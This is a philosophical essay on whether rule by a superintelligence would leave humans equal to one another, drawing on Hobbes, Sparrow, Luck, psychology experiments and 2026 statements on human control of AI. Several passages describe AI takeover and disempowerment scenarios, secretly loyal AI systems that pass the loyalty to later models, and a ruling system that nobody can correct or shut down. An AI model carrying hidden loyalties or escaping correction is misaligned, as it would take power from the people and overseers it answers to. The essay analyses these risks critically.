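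A ruler who needs nobody also loses the usual reasons to change people's ranks. Peter the Great turned slaves into taxpayers to raise revenue, and the elector of Brandenburg confirmed his nobles' power over their peasants to get the nobles' money. A superintelligence with machines to work and fight for it would have no such reason to free peasants or favour nobles. Kulveit and colleagues compare AI-run states with "rentier states", which live on oil money or similar income and so can give their citizens less attention. But those governments still use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A superintelligence might not need even their loyalty, so it would make people equal only if it, or someone directing it, wanted them to be.

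If it did want that, a system that can run many copies of itself could at least read every petition on the day it arrived, so nobody would gain power by choosing which ones it saw. Some people would still write better petitions than others, and a phrase might sway the system for reasons nobody intended. Anyone who discovered such a phrase would have some of the influence the valet had, until the system stopped responding to it.

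We can't assume that a machine would be impartial just because it is a machine. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". The models showed a bias towards "us" and against "them" similar to the one psychologists find in people. A much more capable system might not have this bias, or might conceal it better, so the people living under it would need a way to check.

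### The money to leave

Hobbes's sovereign could hang a violent landlord but did little for a tenant who had nowhere else to live. A superintelligence might be able to give the tenant enough money to move. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so productive that 5 per cent of its output would give everyone $40,000 a year and excellent health care. For 8 billion people, the income alone would total $320 trillion a year, so the economy would have to produce $6,400 trillion, more than fifty times what it produces now. They cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that cheap human-level AI could increase world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years.

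A guaranteed income may be the best part of the case for AI rule, because it protects people from superiors who treat them badly without breaking the law. A maid who will have $40,000 a year even if she quits can leave a rude employer, and the employer, knowing this, may become more polite.

However, the income that makes the maid freer of her employer also makes her dependent on whoever pays it. Governments that rely on their citizens' taxes have a reason to keep those citizens productive and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI produces the wealth and the state hands it out, this reason disappears and the state gains economic power over the people it supports.

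### When talent stops mattering

In the household, the master put the steward in charge partly because the steward could keep accounts. If a machine keeps them better than any human, the steward's skill is no longer a reason to give him authority over the maid. Aquinas thought it would be a waste if the wisest people did not use their wisdom to direct others, but less would be wasted if everyone could get better advice from a machine. This causal claim about what skills would be worth goes further than the comparative claim that human differences look small next to a superintelligence.

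Chess gives some reason to doubt that ranks based on skill would disappear. Computers have been better than the best human players for decades, and a program on an ordinary phone can beat both the world champion and a beginner. Yet chess players still have a world champion, award the title of grandmaster and calculate ratings to the nearest point. They care about how they compare with other people, not with computers, which fits Hobbes's view that people are always comparing themselves with others.

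Unlike a high chess rating, a high salary often gives a person power over those who earn less. AI could remove inequality in wages but increase inequality in investment income. Suppose a surgeon earns $300,000 a year and gets $20,000 from investments, a cleaner earns $30,000 and has no investments, and an heir does no work and gets $300,000 from investments. If machines make human labour worthless and investment income doubles, the surgeon will have $40,000, the cleaner nothing and the heir $600,000. The gap between the surgeon and the cleaner will have shrunk from $290,000 to $40,000, but both will be far below the heir.

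Bostrom and colleagues think there is a real possibility that wealth or influence will become more unequally distributed, which they call concentration, because wages have always been less unequal than incomes from capital. They also discuss permutation, in which people change places. In an extreme case, everybody draws another person's position from an urn. The poor would gain on average, but there would be as many rich and poor people as before. Similarly, an AI company's early employees may overtake old aristocratic families while tenants remain as unequal to their landlords as before.

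People could also rank one another by how good their machines are. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-written laws may become too complicated for anyone to follow without an AI's help. If two neighbours then quarrel about a fence, the one with the better system may win even though the same law applies to both. In *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality*, the political scientist Joshua Foa Dienstag says he thinks human equality is a political achievement that people maintain by making decisions together, and that it would not survive if genetically altered people held themselves apart from everybody else. People with much better AI assistance than their neighbours might be tempted to hold themselves apart too.

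### Who gives the instructions?

If a superintelligence does whatever its owner says, its subjects are really ruled by the owner. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. In the past, a coup needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and it could fail if enough of them refused.

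The three authors describe several ways around this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, and the systems might pass it on when they help build the next generation. A few people could have sole access to a system far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. In each case, the plotters would gain power over people who had been their equals, without having to reward a new nobility for its help.

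Courts are already hearing disputes over who controls AI. The AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Whether a company or a government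 has the last word on what these models may do, fairly few people would hold that power, though voters can eventually remove a government.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how most people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Companies that let AI make their decisions would outcompete those that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals. Elections might continue, but votes would matter less and less as politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones.

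The effect on horizontal equality would probably change over time. At first, people who owned the machines would rise above those who had lived by their labour. In the more extreme scenarios, even the owners would lose control, because markets and governments would move too fast for any human to follow. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them. Although they don't mention it, the comparison also fits inequality among people, since cows under the same farmer still have a pecking order, and a dominant cow will push a weaker one away from the feed.

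*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progresses without interruption while humans lose their influence. If progress stopped halfway, people might be stuck for a long time at the stage where a few owners direct everyone else's machines. That stage would be worse for horizontal equality than either the beginning or the end.

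### A system that answers to nobody, and a board of twelve

Suppose a superintelligence governs a country of ten million people. It makes the laws, judges disputes and pays everyone the same income, and machines do all its police and office work. Nobody can instruct it, retrain it or switch it off, and it treats everyone alike. We can ask how well this system meets the four conditions under which a common superior leaves its subjects with no power over one another.

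A superintelligence can go a long way towards exclusive subjection, in which people are subject to it and not to one another. An income from the system lets a tenant leave a bad landlord, and its police machines stop a violent husband. But a husband who controls his wife by sulking and finding fault breaks no law, and the system could stop him only by watching every home. It therefore has to either let some people remain subject to others or take away everyone's privacy.

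A superintelligence could apply the same rules to everyone and still leave some people with power over others. If it protects every existing title to land, it treats all owners alike, but someone who owns half a province keeps a good deal of power over the people who live there. To rule everyone on the same terms, it would have to consider how much power its rules give people over each other, as well as whether the rules mention anyone by name.

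It has no human deputies at all, so it meets the third condition completely, which no king ever did.

Nobody has special influence over it either, though its engineers once did. If they gave it a dislike of gambling, everyone now lives without casinos because of them. But they can no longer change it and, like everyone else, they can't open a casino or get a maid dismissed.

So the ten million people would be close to horizontal equality, in the limited sense of not having power over one another. Dienstag would still think they had lost the equality that matters to him, because they would no longer govern themselves together.

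Now suppose that a board of twelve people can instruct the same system by majority vote. On the first day the board gives no instructions, so the laws, the courts and everyone's income stay the same.

If we still count the system as the common superior, three of the four conditions fail. People are subject to the board as well as to the system. The terms are unequal because only the twelve board members have votes. Those twelve also have special influence, since any seven of them can get the system to do whatever they like. The remaining condition holds because the system still has no human deputies, but this is now a danger, because the seven don't need anyone else's cooperation.

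If we instead count the board as the common superior, its subjects are the other 9,999,988 people, who may be just as equal to each other as before. They have no other master, the same laws apply to all of them, and none of them is an official. The condition about influence is now the hardest to meet, because board members have spouses and old friends, and anyone who can complain to a board member in private about a neighbour has the valet's power. The other conditions also fail if seven members decide to give their friends an estate or a tax exemption.

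The board therefore adds a rank of twelve people above everyone else, and perhaps a second rank of people who know them. It would matter to Kolodny whether the board ever used its power, but republicans would object even if it never did.

People would mind partly because most of them, according to Bostrom and colleagues, would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives. If the country chose its board by lottery, each citizen would have about a one in 833,000 chance of getting a twelfth of the power over ten million lives. On average, that is still power over one life each, but almost everyone would end up with none.

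Rotating the board's seats would help much less than rotating the steward's job among eleven servants, because even with twelve new members every month, it would take more than 69,000 years for all ten million people to serve.

Electing the board seems more promising, since its members would then have to answer to everyone else. But a board that lost an election could order the system to ignore the result. The voters are safe only if the system would refuse that order, as the protected queen's soldiers would refuse to rob the baker. In that case the board isn't fully in charge, because the system has built-in limits that the members can't vote away.

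That solution requires people to know what the system would do, and the secret loyalties described in *AI-Enabled Coups* would make this hard. A system that answers to nobody and one that secretly answers to seven people could behave identically for years. Removing the board altogether would also leave nobody able to correct the system if it turned out to have a serious fault. The ten million would still be equal to one another, but they would all suffer from the fault.

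### Do machines make people kinder to each other?

Relations between people depend on their attitudes as well as their powers, and there is some experimental evidence about attitudes. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, reasoned that people who think about robots may notice how much they have in common with other humans. Christians and Muslims, for example, have different beliefs but are both made of flesh and blood. They tested this idea in six studies with more than 3,000 people, asking mainly about attitudes to immigrants and to people of another race, religion or sexual orientation.

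| Study | People | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Compared anxiety about robots with anxiety about other human groups | People more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about other groups (r = −0.18) |
| 2 | 323 | Gave people an article saying either that robots were taking jobs or that this was largely a myth | The first article reduced anxiety about other groups and unwillingness to live near them (both d = 0.22) |
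| 3 | 599 | Had people rate other groups as doctors, leaders or in-laws, with or without a robot on the list | Other groups scored 7.7 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 100, when the list included a robot |
| 4 | 729 | Had people share out bonuses averaging $100 in an imaginary community with or without robots | The gap between White and Black workers was $4.67 without robots and $1.29 with them |
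| 5 | 583 | Had people write about robots, an anxious moment or breakfast | No overall effect on prejudice |
| 6 | 607 | Told some people that robots might soon marry, take jobs and run for office | Other groups scored 5.2 points higher, on the same scale as in Study 3 |

Jackson and colleagues estimated that prejudice fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation overall (d = 0.26). If we picked one person who had been thinking about robots and one who hadn't, the first would be less prejudiced about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if thinking about robots made no difference.

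Even this small effect may partly reflect how the studies were designed. In Study 3, a Muslim son-in-law may have scored higher just because the alternative on the list was a robot. The text in Study 6 was somewhat leading, since it asked people to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common. In Study 5, people who wrote about robots put about one more group in the same category as themselves, and people who included more groups tended to be less prejudiced. But the robot essays did not reduce prejudice overall. The researchers suspect that an absorbing sorting task weakened the effect.

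They also compared 37 countries over 42 years and found the opposite pattern. Explicit prejudice grew more in the countries that automated fastest, and rising unemployment partly explained this.

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, found the same in individuals. They ran 12 studies with a total of 31,581 people. Seven of the studies used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. In these, people who worried more about automation also had more negative attitudes toward immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, the link held after the researchers controlled for political ideology and for worries about other threats to jobs, such as companies moving work abroad.

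The last study was an experiment, so unlike a survey it could test whether one attitude causes the other. People imagined a company that needed to cut costs, either by restructuring or by automating tasks, and decided what percentage of each kind of worker to lay off. They laid off a larger share of the immigrants when the company was automating than when it was restructuring.

In other studies, information about automation didn't change people's views on immigration and trade. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three such studies, in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that automation threatened jobs more than immigration did.

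The results of Jackson and colleagues and of Gamez-Djokic and Waytz may be compatible. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people draw together when they see robots as a separate group, but compete when they see automation as an economic change. The tasks may also help explain the difference, since Jackson and colleagues had people hand out bonuses, while Gamez-Djokic and Waytz had them take away jobs. If so, a superintelligence that provided for everyone might improve relations between human groups, while one that left people to compete for the remaining work would make them worse.

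Newer research is mixed. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* supports the hopeful view by linking experience of AI with a stronger sense of belonging to humanity as a whole. But Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that when a robot or chatbot seems to have social and emotional abilities, people credit it with a humanlike mind, then see other people as less human and treat human employees worse. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities that humans lack, because people then contrasted it with humans instead of likening it to them. A superintelligence might well have both kinds of ability, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

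Researchers have used chatbots to reduce hostility between supporters of opposing political parties. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) asked people to choose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with a political opponent and time spent thinking about their own death. They found the conversation about as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death if the opponent was human, but only 5.06 minutes if it was an AI representing a typical opponent. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a study of 1,982 people, even a chatbot that spoke for the other party and disagreed with participants left them feeling slightly warmer towards that party than a chatbot from their own side that agreed with them. These studies don't replicate the work on robots, because the AI represented other people instead of reminding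 participants what humans have in common. But they suggest that a ruler with good chatbots could make its subjects feel warmer or more hostile towards each other.

Neither Jackson and colleagues nor Gamez-Djokic and Waytz tested rule by an AI. In the bonus experiment, participants controlled the money and the robots were fellow workers of roughly equal status. Study 3 came closer, since people rated a humanoid robot as a possible politician, company manager or military commander, but none of them had to obey one. Unlike a robot colleague, a ruler can reward people for informing on their neighbours or give some of them better terms than others. Subjects competing for its favour may not feel much solidarity, no matter how different the ruler is from all of them.

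## Is subjection to a superintelligence more like subjection to God or to a king?

A ruling superintelligence would have no better claim to rule than a king, since humans made it and don't owe it their existence. But like God, it would be a different kind of being from its subjects, and it might be impossible for them to depose. Older arguments that common subjection makes humans equal relied on different features of the superior, so some apply to a superintelligence better than others.

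| | God, as believers describe him | Hobbes's king | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made whom? | God made the subjects | The subjects made the king's office | Some humans made the machine |
| Did the subjects authorise the ruler? | Mostly not, though Israel accepted a covenant | Yes | Perhaps |
| Is the ruler the same kind of being? | No | Yes | No |
| Is the ruler a rival for honour? | No | Sometimes | To some people, at first |
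| Can the subjects remove the ruler? | No | Yes, at great risk | Perhaps early on |

### Who made whom, and who agreed to it?

Locke thought people were God's property because God had made them. A superintelligence did not make people, so this argument gives it no claim on them. If making a thing confers ownership of it, the superintelligence belongs to the engineers who built it, and if it governed everyone else, the engineers would own the ruler of everyone else.

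Even the engineers' claim to own a superintelligence as its makers may be weak by Locke's standards. In the *First Treatise*, he denies that a father owns his children as their maker, partly because no father knows how to put a child together. Engineers know how to train a large AI model, but they can't explain in much detail how the trained model works. If earlier AI systems design the superintelligence, humans will have made it only indirectly.

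The claim in Leviticus that God owns the Israelites because he rescued them seems to apply better to a superintelligence, which might rescue people from cancer or war. But a surgeon who saves a patient's life doesn't own the patient. The Israelites also believed that their rescuer had created the world, which probably made his claim to own them easier to accept.

Hobbes's argument requires only a covenant among the subjects, so a country could vote by referendum to give power to a machine on terms identical for every citizen. Hobbes always describes the sovereign as a man or an assembly, but he opens *Leviathan* by calling the state an "Artificiall Man", in a passage about watches and other self-moving machines, so a machine sovereign might not have shocked him.

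However, a superintelligence could come to power without a vote, if a company installed it or governments relied on it a little more each year. Hobbes might say that its subjects had authorised it too, by living under its protection, but such consent would be as weak a sign of their standing as submission to a conqueror is.

Hobbes also gave subjects a reason to expect decent treatment from a king. In chapter 19 he says that a king can be rich and strong only if his subjects are, so his private interest is the same as the public's. This argument was optimistic about kings, and it doesn't apply to a ruler whose machines do the work and the fighting.

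### A different kind of being

Gregory held that God gave human beings dominion over animals but not over one another. A king, being human, has to explain why this doesn't count against him. A superintelligence isn't human, but that alone doesn't give it a right to rule, just as it doesn't give a tiger one. To defend its rule, someone would also have to claim that it is as far above people as people are above cattle, and that a being so far above others may rule them. Gregory would have rejected the second claim, because he thought people ruled animals by God's gift. Someone who keeps that claim but leaves God out must accept that a sufficiently intelligent being may rule people as people rule cattle.

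Hobbes's account of honour applies better to a superintelligence. In chapter 11 of Leviathan, he says that a man who receives a favour too large to repay from someone he considers his equal will secretly hate him for it. A favour from an acknowledged superior inclines him to love, because it puts him no lower than he already was. So a sick man might mind less if a superintelligence cured him than if his rich cousin paid for the treatment. But this applies only to people who have stopped comparing themselves with the machine, and a translator who has just lost her job to one may well see it as a rival.

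Barclay's argument about hats doesn't carry over to a superintelligence. He told people not to take off their hats or bow to earls because such signs of worship belong to God. It isn't obvious that a machine deserves worship for being clever and powerful. If it doesn't, someone who bows to an earl isn't giving him anything owed to the machine.

Hobbes's point that anyone can kill anyone applies even to kings, and subjects who won't kill a king can wait for him to die. A superintelligence with copies in many places wouldn't have these weaknesses. As with God, ambitious subjects would have no hope of taking its place, so they would have less reason to fight over that position. But believers don't want to depose God, because they think he can do no wrong, whereas people might urgently need to remove a superintelligence that had made a mistake.

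### A kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligence we couldn't remove would make us its slaves even if it treated us well. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that once computers got control, we would survive at their sufferance, and with luck they might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about this have looked for ways to make a superintelligence that stays friendly to humans. Sparrow thinks we will still be pets even if they succeed.

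His argument depends on republican freedom, the idea that a free person does not live at anyone else's mercy, however kind that other person is. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, holds that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other could make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as they themselves judge them. A law that citizens control can therefore restrict them without dominating them. But a rider who lets his horse wander still dominates it, because he can pull on the reins whenever he chooses.

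Sparrow considers several ways a friendly superintelligence might avoid dominating us. It might interfere only for our own good, but he says a dictator who did that would still be a dictator. It might ask us what we wanted and then do it. Sparrow agrees that people can be free under a government that listens to them, but only if they can stop it when it fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume we could not overthrow one.

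The makers of a superintelligence might also guarantee that it would never want to harm us. Sparrow replies that it would still have the power to harm us if it wanted to. To leave us free, it would have to be incapable of acting against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine. If someone did but gave it a mistaken idea of our interests, its fixed motives would make the mistake more dangerous.

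Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are rich and others poor. Sparrow thinks we would fail this test with a superintelligence and would try to please it, much as dogs and cats try to please us.

However, people could fail the eyeball test with their ruler and still pass it with each other. In the country of ten million people whose ruling system is accountable to nobody, a tenant with a guaranteed income can look her landlord in the eye, probably more easily than most tenants can now, though neither can look at the system's cameras with the same confidence. Sparrow says that freedom requires "equality of a certain sort", and the equality missing in this country is between ruler and ruled. His argument gives no reason to think that the tenant and the landlord are unequal.

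One objection to Sparrow is that a crowd able to overthrow a government could also burn down my house, and I couldn't stop it. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, my neighbours dominate me even in a republic. Thomas Simpson argues along these lines in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Republicans can reply that a crowd that hasn't formed isn't anybody's master yet, because a great many people would have to agree before it could act. This reply is fairly good, and it also helps Sparrow, since a superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

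### Does God dominate us too?

Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that if Sparrow is right about a friendly superintelligence, he seems to be right about God too. Like Sparrow's dictator, God is benevolent, and nobody can overthrow him or meet him as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should apparently hope that God doesn't exist.

Sparrow suspects that a machine that could never want to harm us might not be a real agent, and so might not be genuinely intelligent. God is a problem for this view too, because a perfectly good God can't want to do evil, and people don't usually conclude that he isn't an agent. Luck adds that you are presumably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and you are still an agent. If he is right, a superintelligence could have built-in limits on what it wants, though someone would still have to find out how to build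 one.

Luck thinks admirers of Pettit may be surprised to find themselves hoping there is no God, but some people have hoped for this. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin argued in *God and the State* that if God exists, man is a slave, and that since man can and must be free, God does not exist. This is a poor proof of atheism, but it shows that Bakunin disliked even a perfect master. In *The Last Word* (1997), the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that he hoped there was no God, and guessed that this "cosmic authority problem" was fairly common.

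Luck avoids the conclusion by denying that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity has a superintelligence that can't act against human interests. People grow decadent, fear that other civilisations will threaten their luxuries, and destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In a second future, the superintelligence can act against human interests when this is right, and it stops people from doing this. Luck thinks the second future is better, although the machine dominates people in it. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while something is still able to stop us for the right reasons. He compares this with childhood, citing Anca Gheaus's argument that parents could lose all arbitrary power over their children only if the children gave up more important things, such as intimacy and good care.

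Luck's story shows that it would be good if something could stop humanity from committing genocide, but not that it should have any other power over us. A lifeguard must be able to pull me out of the water, but she doesn't need the power to choose my career. Luck could answer that anything strong enough to stop a spacefaring civilisation could also do whatever else it liked. That is probably true, but then his argument depends on whether the machine deserves our trust, and Luck says he isn't particularly confident that it would. In their reply to Luck, *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call his approach "highly problematic" if we understand how such a machine works, and even more so if we don't.

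### Proud to be a servant

A simpler reply to Sparrow is that billions of people have lived under a God they thought supreme, and most don't seem to have felt demeaned. Many have even been proud of it. The common Muslim name Abdullah means "servant of God", and the Arabic word for "servant" can also mean "slave". This is awkward for Sparrow, who assumes that people can usually tell whether someone is dominating them.

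People's pride in serving a master depends on what they think of him. In Rome, some of the emperor's slaves had higher status than many free men because they belonged to the emperor. Believers think that God is perfectly good, made them and loves them. It is harder to imagine people taking the same pride in serving a superintelligence, especially if they had met the engineers who built it.

God also leaves many everyday decisions to people. A devout farmer may believe that God cares how he treats his labourers, but he usually decides for himself when to sow his barley. A superintelligence that ran the country might choose the date for him. Where religion governed daily life closely, it usually did so through human deputies, whom people often resented. The experience of believers is therefore weak evidence about how people would feel under a ruler that managed their lives directly.

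There is some evidence that people's attitudes to God affect their attitudes to AI. Luck cites a 2020 paper by Spatola and Urbanska, who found that people seem to draw parallels between AI and divine beings, and a 2023 paper by Karataş and Cutright, who found that people thought more favourably of AI after being asked to think about God. If this effect is real, people might accept a machine as a ruler partly because it reminds them of a being they already trust. The bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick, in an essay comparing ideas about AI and divinity, warns that "Blind acceptance is dangerous", which applies here because reminding people of God doesn't make a machine trustworthy.

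### Can a machine be someone's social superior?

Another reply is that a superintelligence could have us in its power without lowering anyone's social rank. Villagers who live near a bear know that it could kill them, and they keep out of its way. But they don't think the bear outranks them, and a man who runs from it needn't lose rank among his neighbours.

A ruling superintelligence would be less like a bear than this reply suggests. Unlike a bear, it might issue orders, judge disputes and listen to excuses, and people would plead with it as they plead with human officials.

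But if Kolodny is right that only "natural individuals" can be inferior or superior to each other, no machine can be our social superior. He says this "seems plausible in itself" and gives no further argument. He makes the claim while discussing whether groups and "artificial persons" can have complaints about inferiority, and he wasn't considering AI.

Kolodny can treat subjection to a state as subjection to the officials who act for it, but a superintelligence that nobody instructs has no such officials. His account of states therefore doesn't show that a machine can't be a superior. If the word "natural" excludes machines, it does so by definition, and the definition still needs a principle to justify it.

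Suppose that an alien and a machine govern a colony in alternate years. They make the same decisions for the same stated reasons, and the colonists obey them equally promptly. The alien is presumably a natural individual, so the colonists could be beneath it. It would be odd if they regained their standing each time the machine took over.

The missing principle might be that people can be beneath only a conscious being. This would exclude a machine without experiences, as it excludes the clock that docks the maid's wages. People do care whether there is a mind behind what happens to them. A rude letter hurts much less once we learn that a faulty printer produced it. On this view, though, the colonists' rank might depend on a fact about the second governor that they could never discover and that made no difference to how it treated them. The principle would also stop protecting their rank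 if the machine turned out to be conscious.

Someone might instead say that rank is insulting only between beings who start as equals. A cobbler can resent a duke's higher rank because the duke is only another man, but nobody starts as the equal of a superintelligence. This explains why losing to a machine at chess isn't humiliating. It is less convincing when applied to commands, because a person's claim to run his own life doesn't depend on being as clever as whoever wants to run it for him.

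So Kolodny hasn't given a reason to exclude AI, though one based on consciousness may be available. Even a good reason would help only if no human directed the machine, because otherwise people would be beneath whoever directed it. It also wouldn't answer Sparrow's worry about freedom, since the villagers still can't leave the house when the bear is outside, even if they keep their rank.

### Three statements from 2026

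In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. Part of their reasoning, quoted in Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. They think, as Sparrow does, that good intentions in a machine are not enough, but unlike him they want to keep building AI.

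Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence may be relative to people, and that a company prove it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. This comes close to limiting the vertical hierarchy between a superintelligence and humans, but they justify it by appealing to agency, freedom and human control, not equality. They come nearest to equality when they say that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power.

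A month earlier, on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, had told a meeting of AI scientists that machines are instruments, not persons. He objected to giving AI systems rights or legal personhood because this could obscure human responsibility and leave anyone they harmed facing a faceless entity. He also said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always stay under effective human control. His concern was that a human being should be answerable for what machines do. He did not argue, as Lilburne did, that an absolute ruler on earth usurps God's place. He called for people to share the benefits of AI fairly, especially with those most in need, but he didn't use this appeal to equality in the distribution of goods as a reason for human control.

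*Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a document the company uses to train its Claude models. When Claude's aims conflict, Anthropic wants it generally to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development because, the company says, current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This reason would weaken if researchers could show that a model's values were good, whereas Sparrow's objection would be just as strong. Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, which protects people from one another.

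None of the three statements gives equality as its reason for keeping humans in control. Human control need not make people equal, since a board of twelve people with sole command of a superintelligence would count as human control. Altman and Brockman's concern about concentrated power, Leo's wish that technology should not serve only a privileged few, and Anthropic's rule against illegitimate seizures of power are all reasons to oppose such a board. A demand for human oversight would be a reason to oppose it only if the demand specified which humans will do the overseeing.
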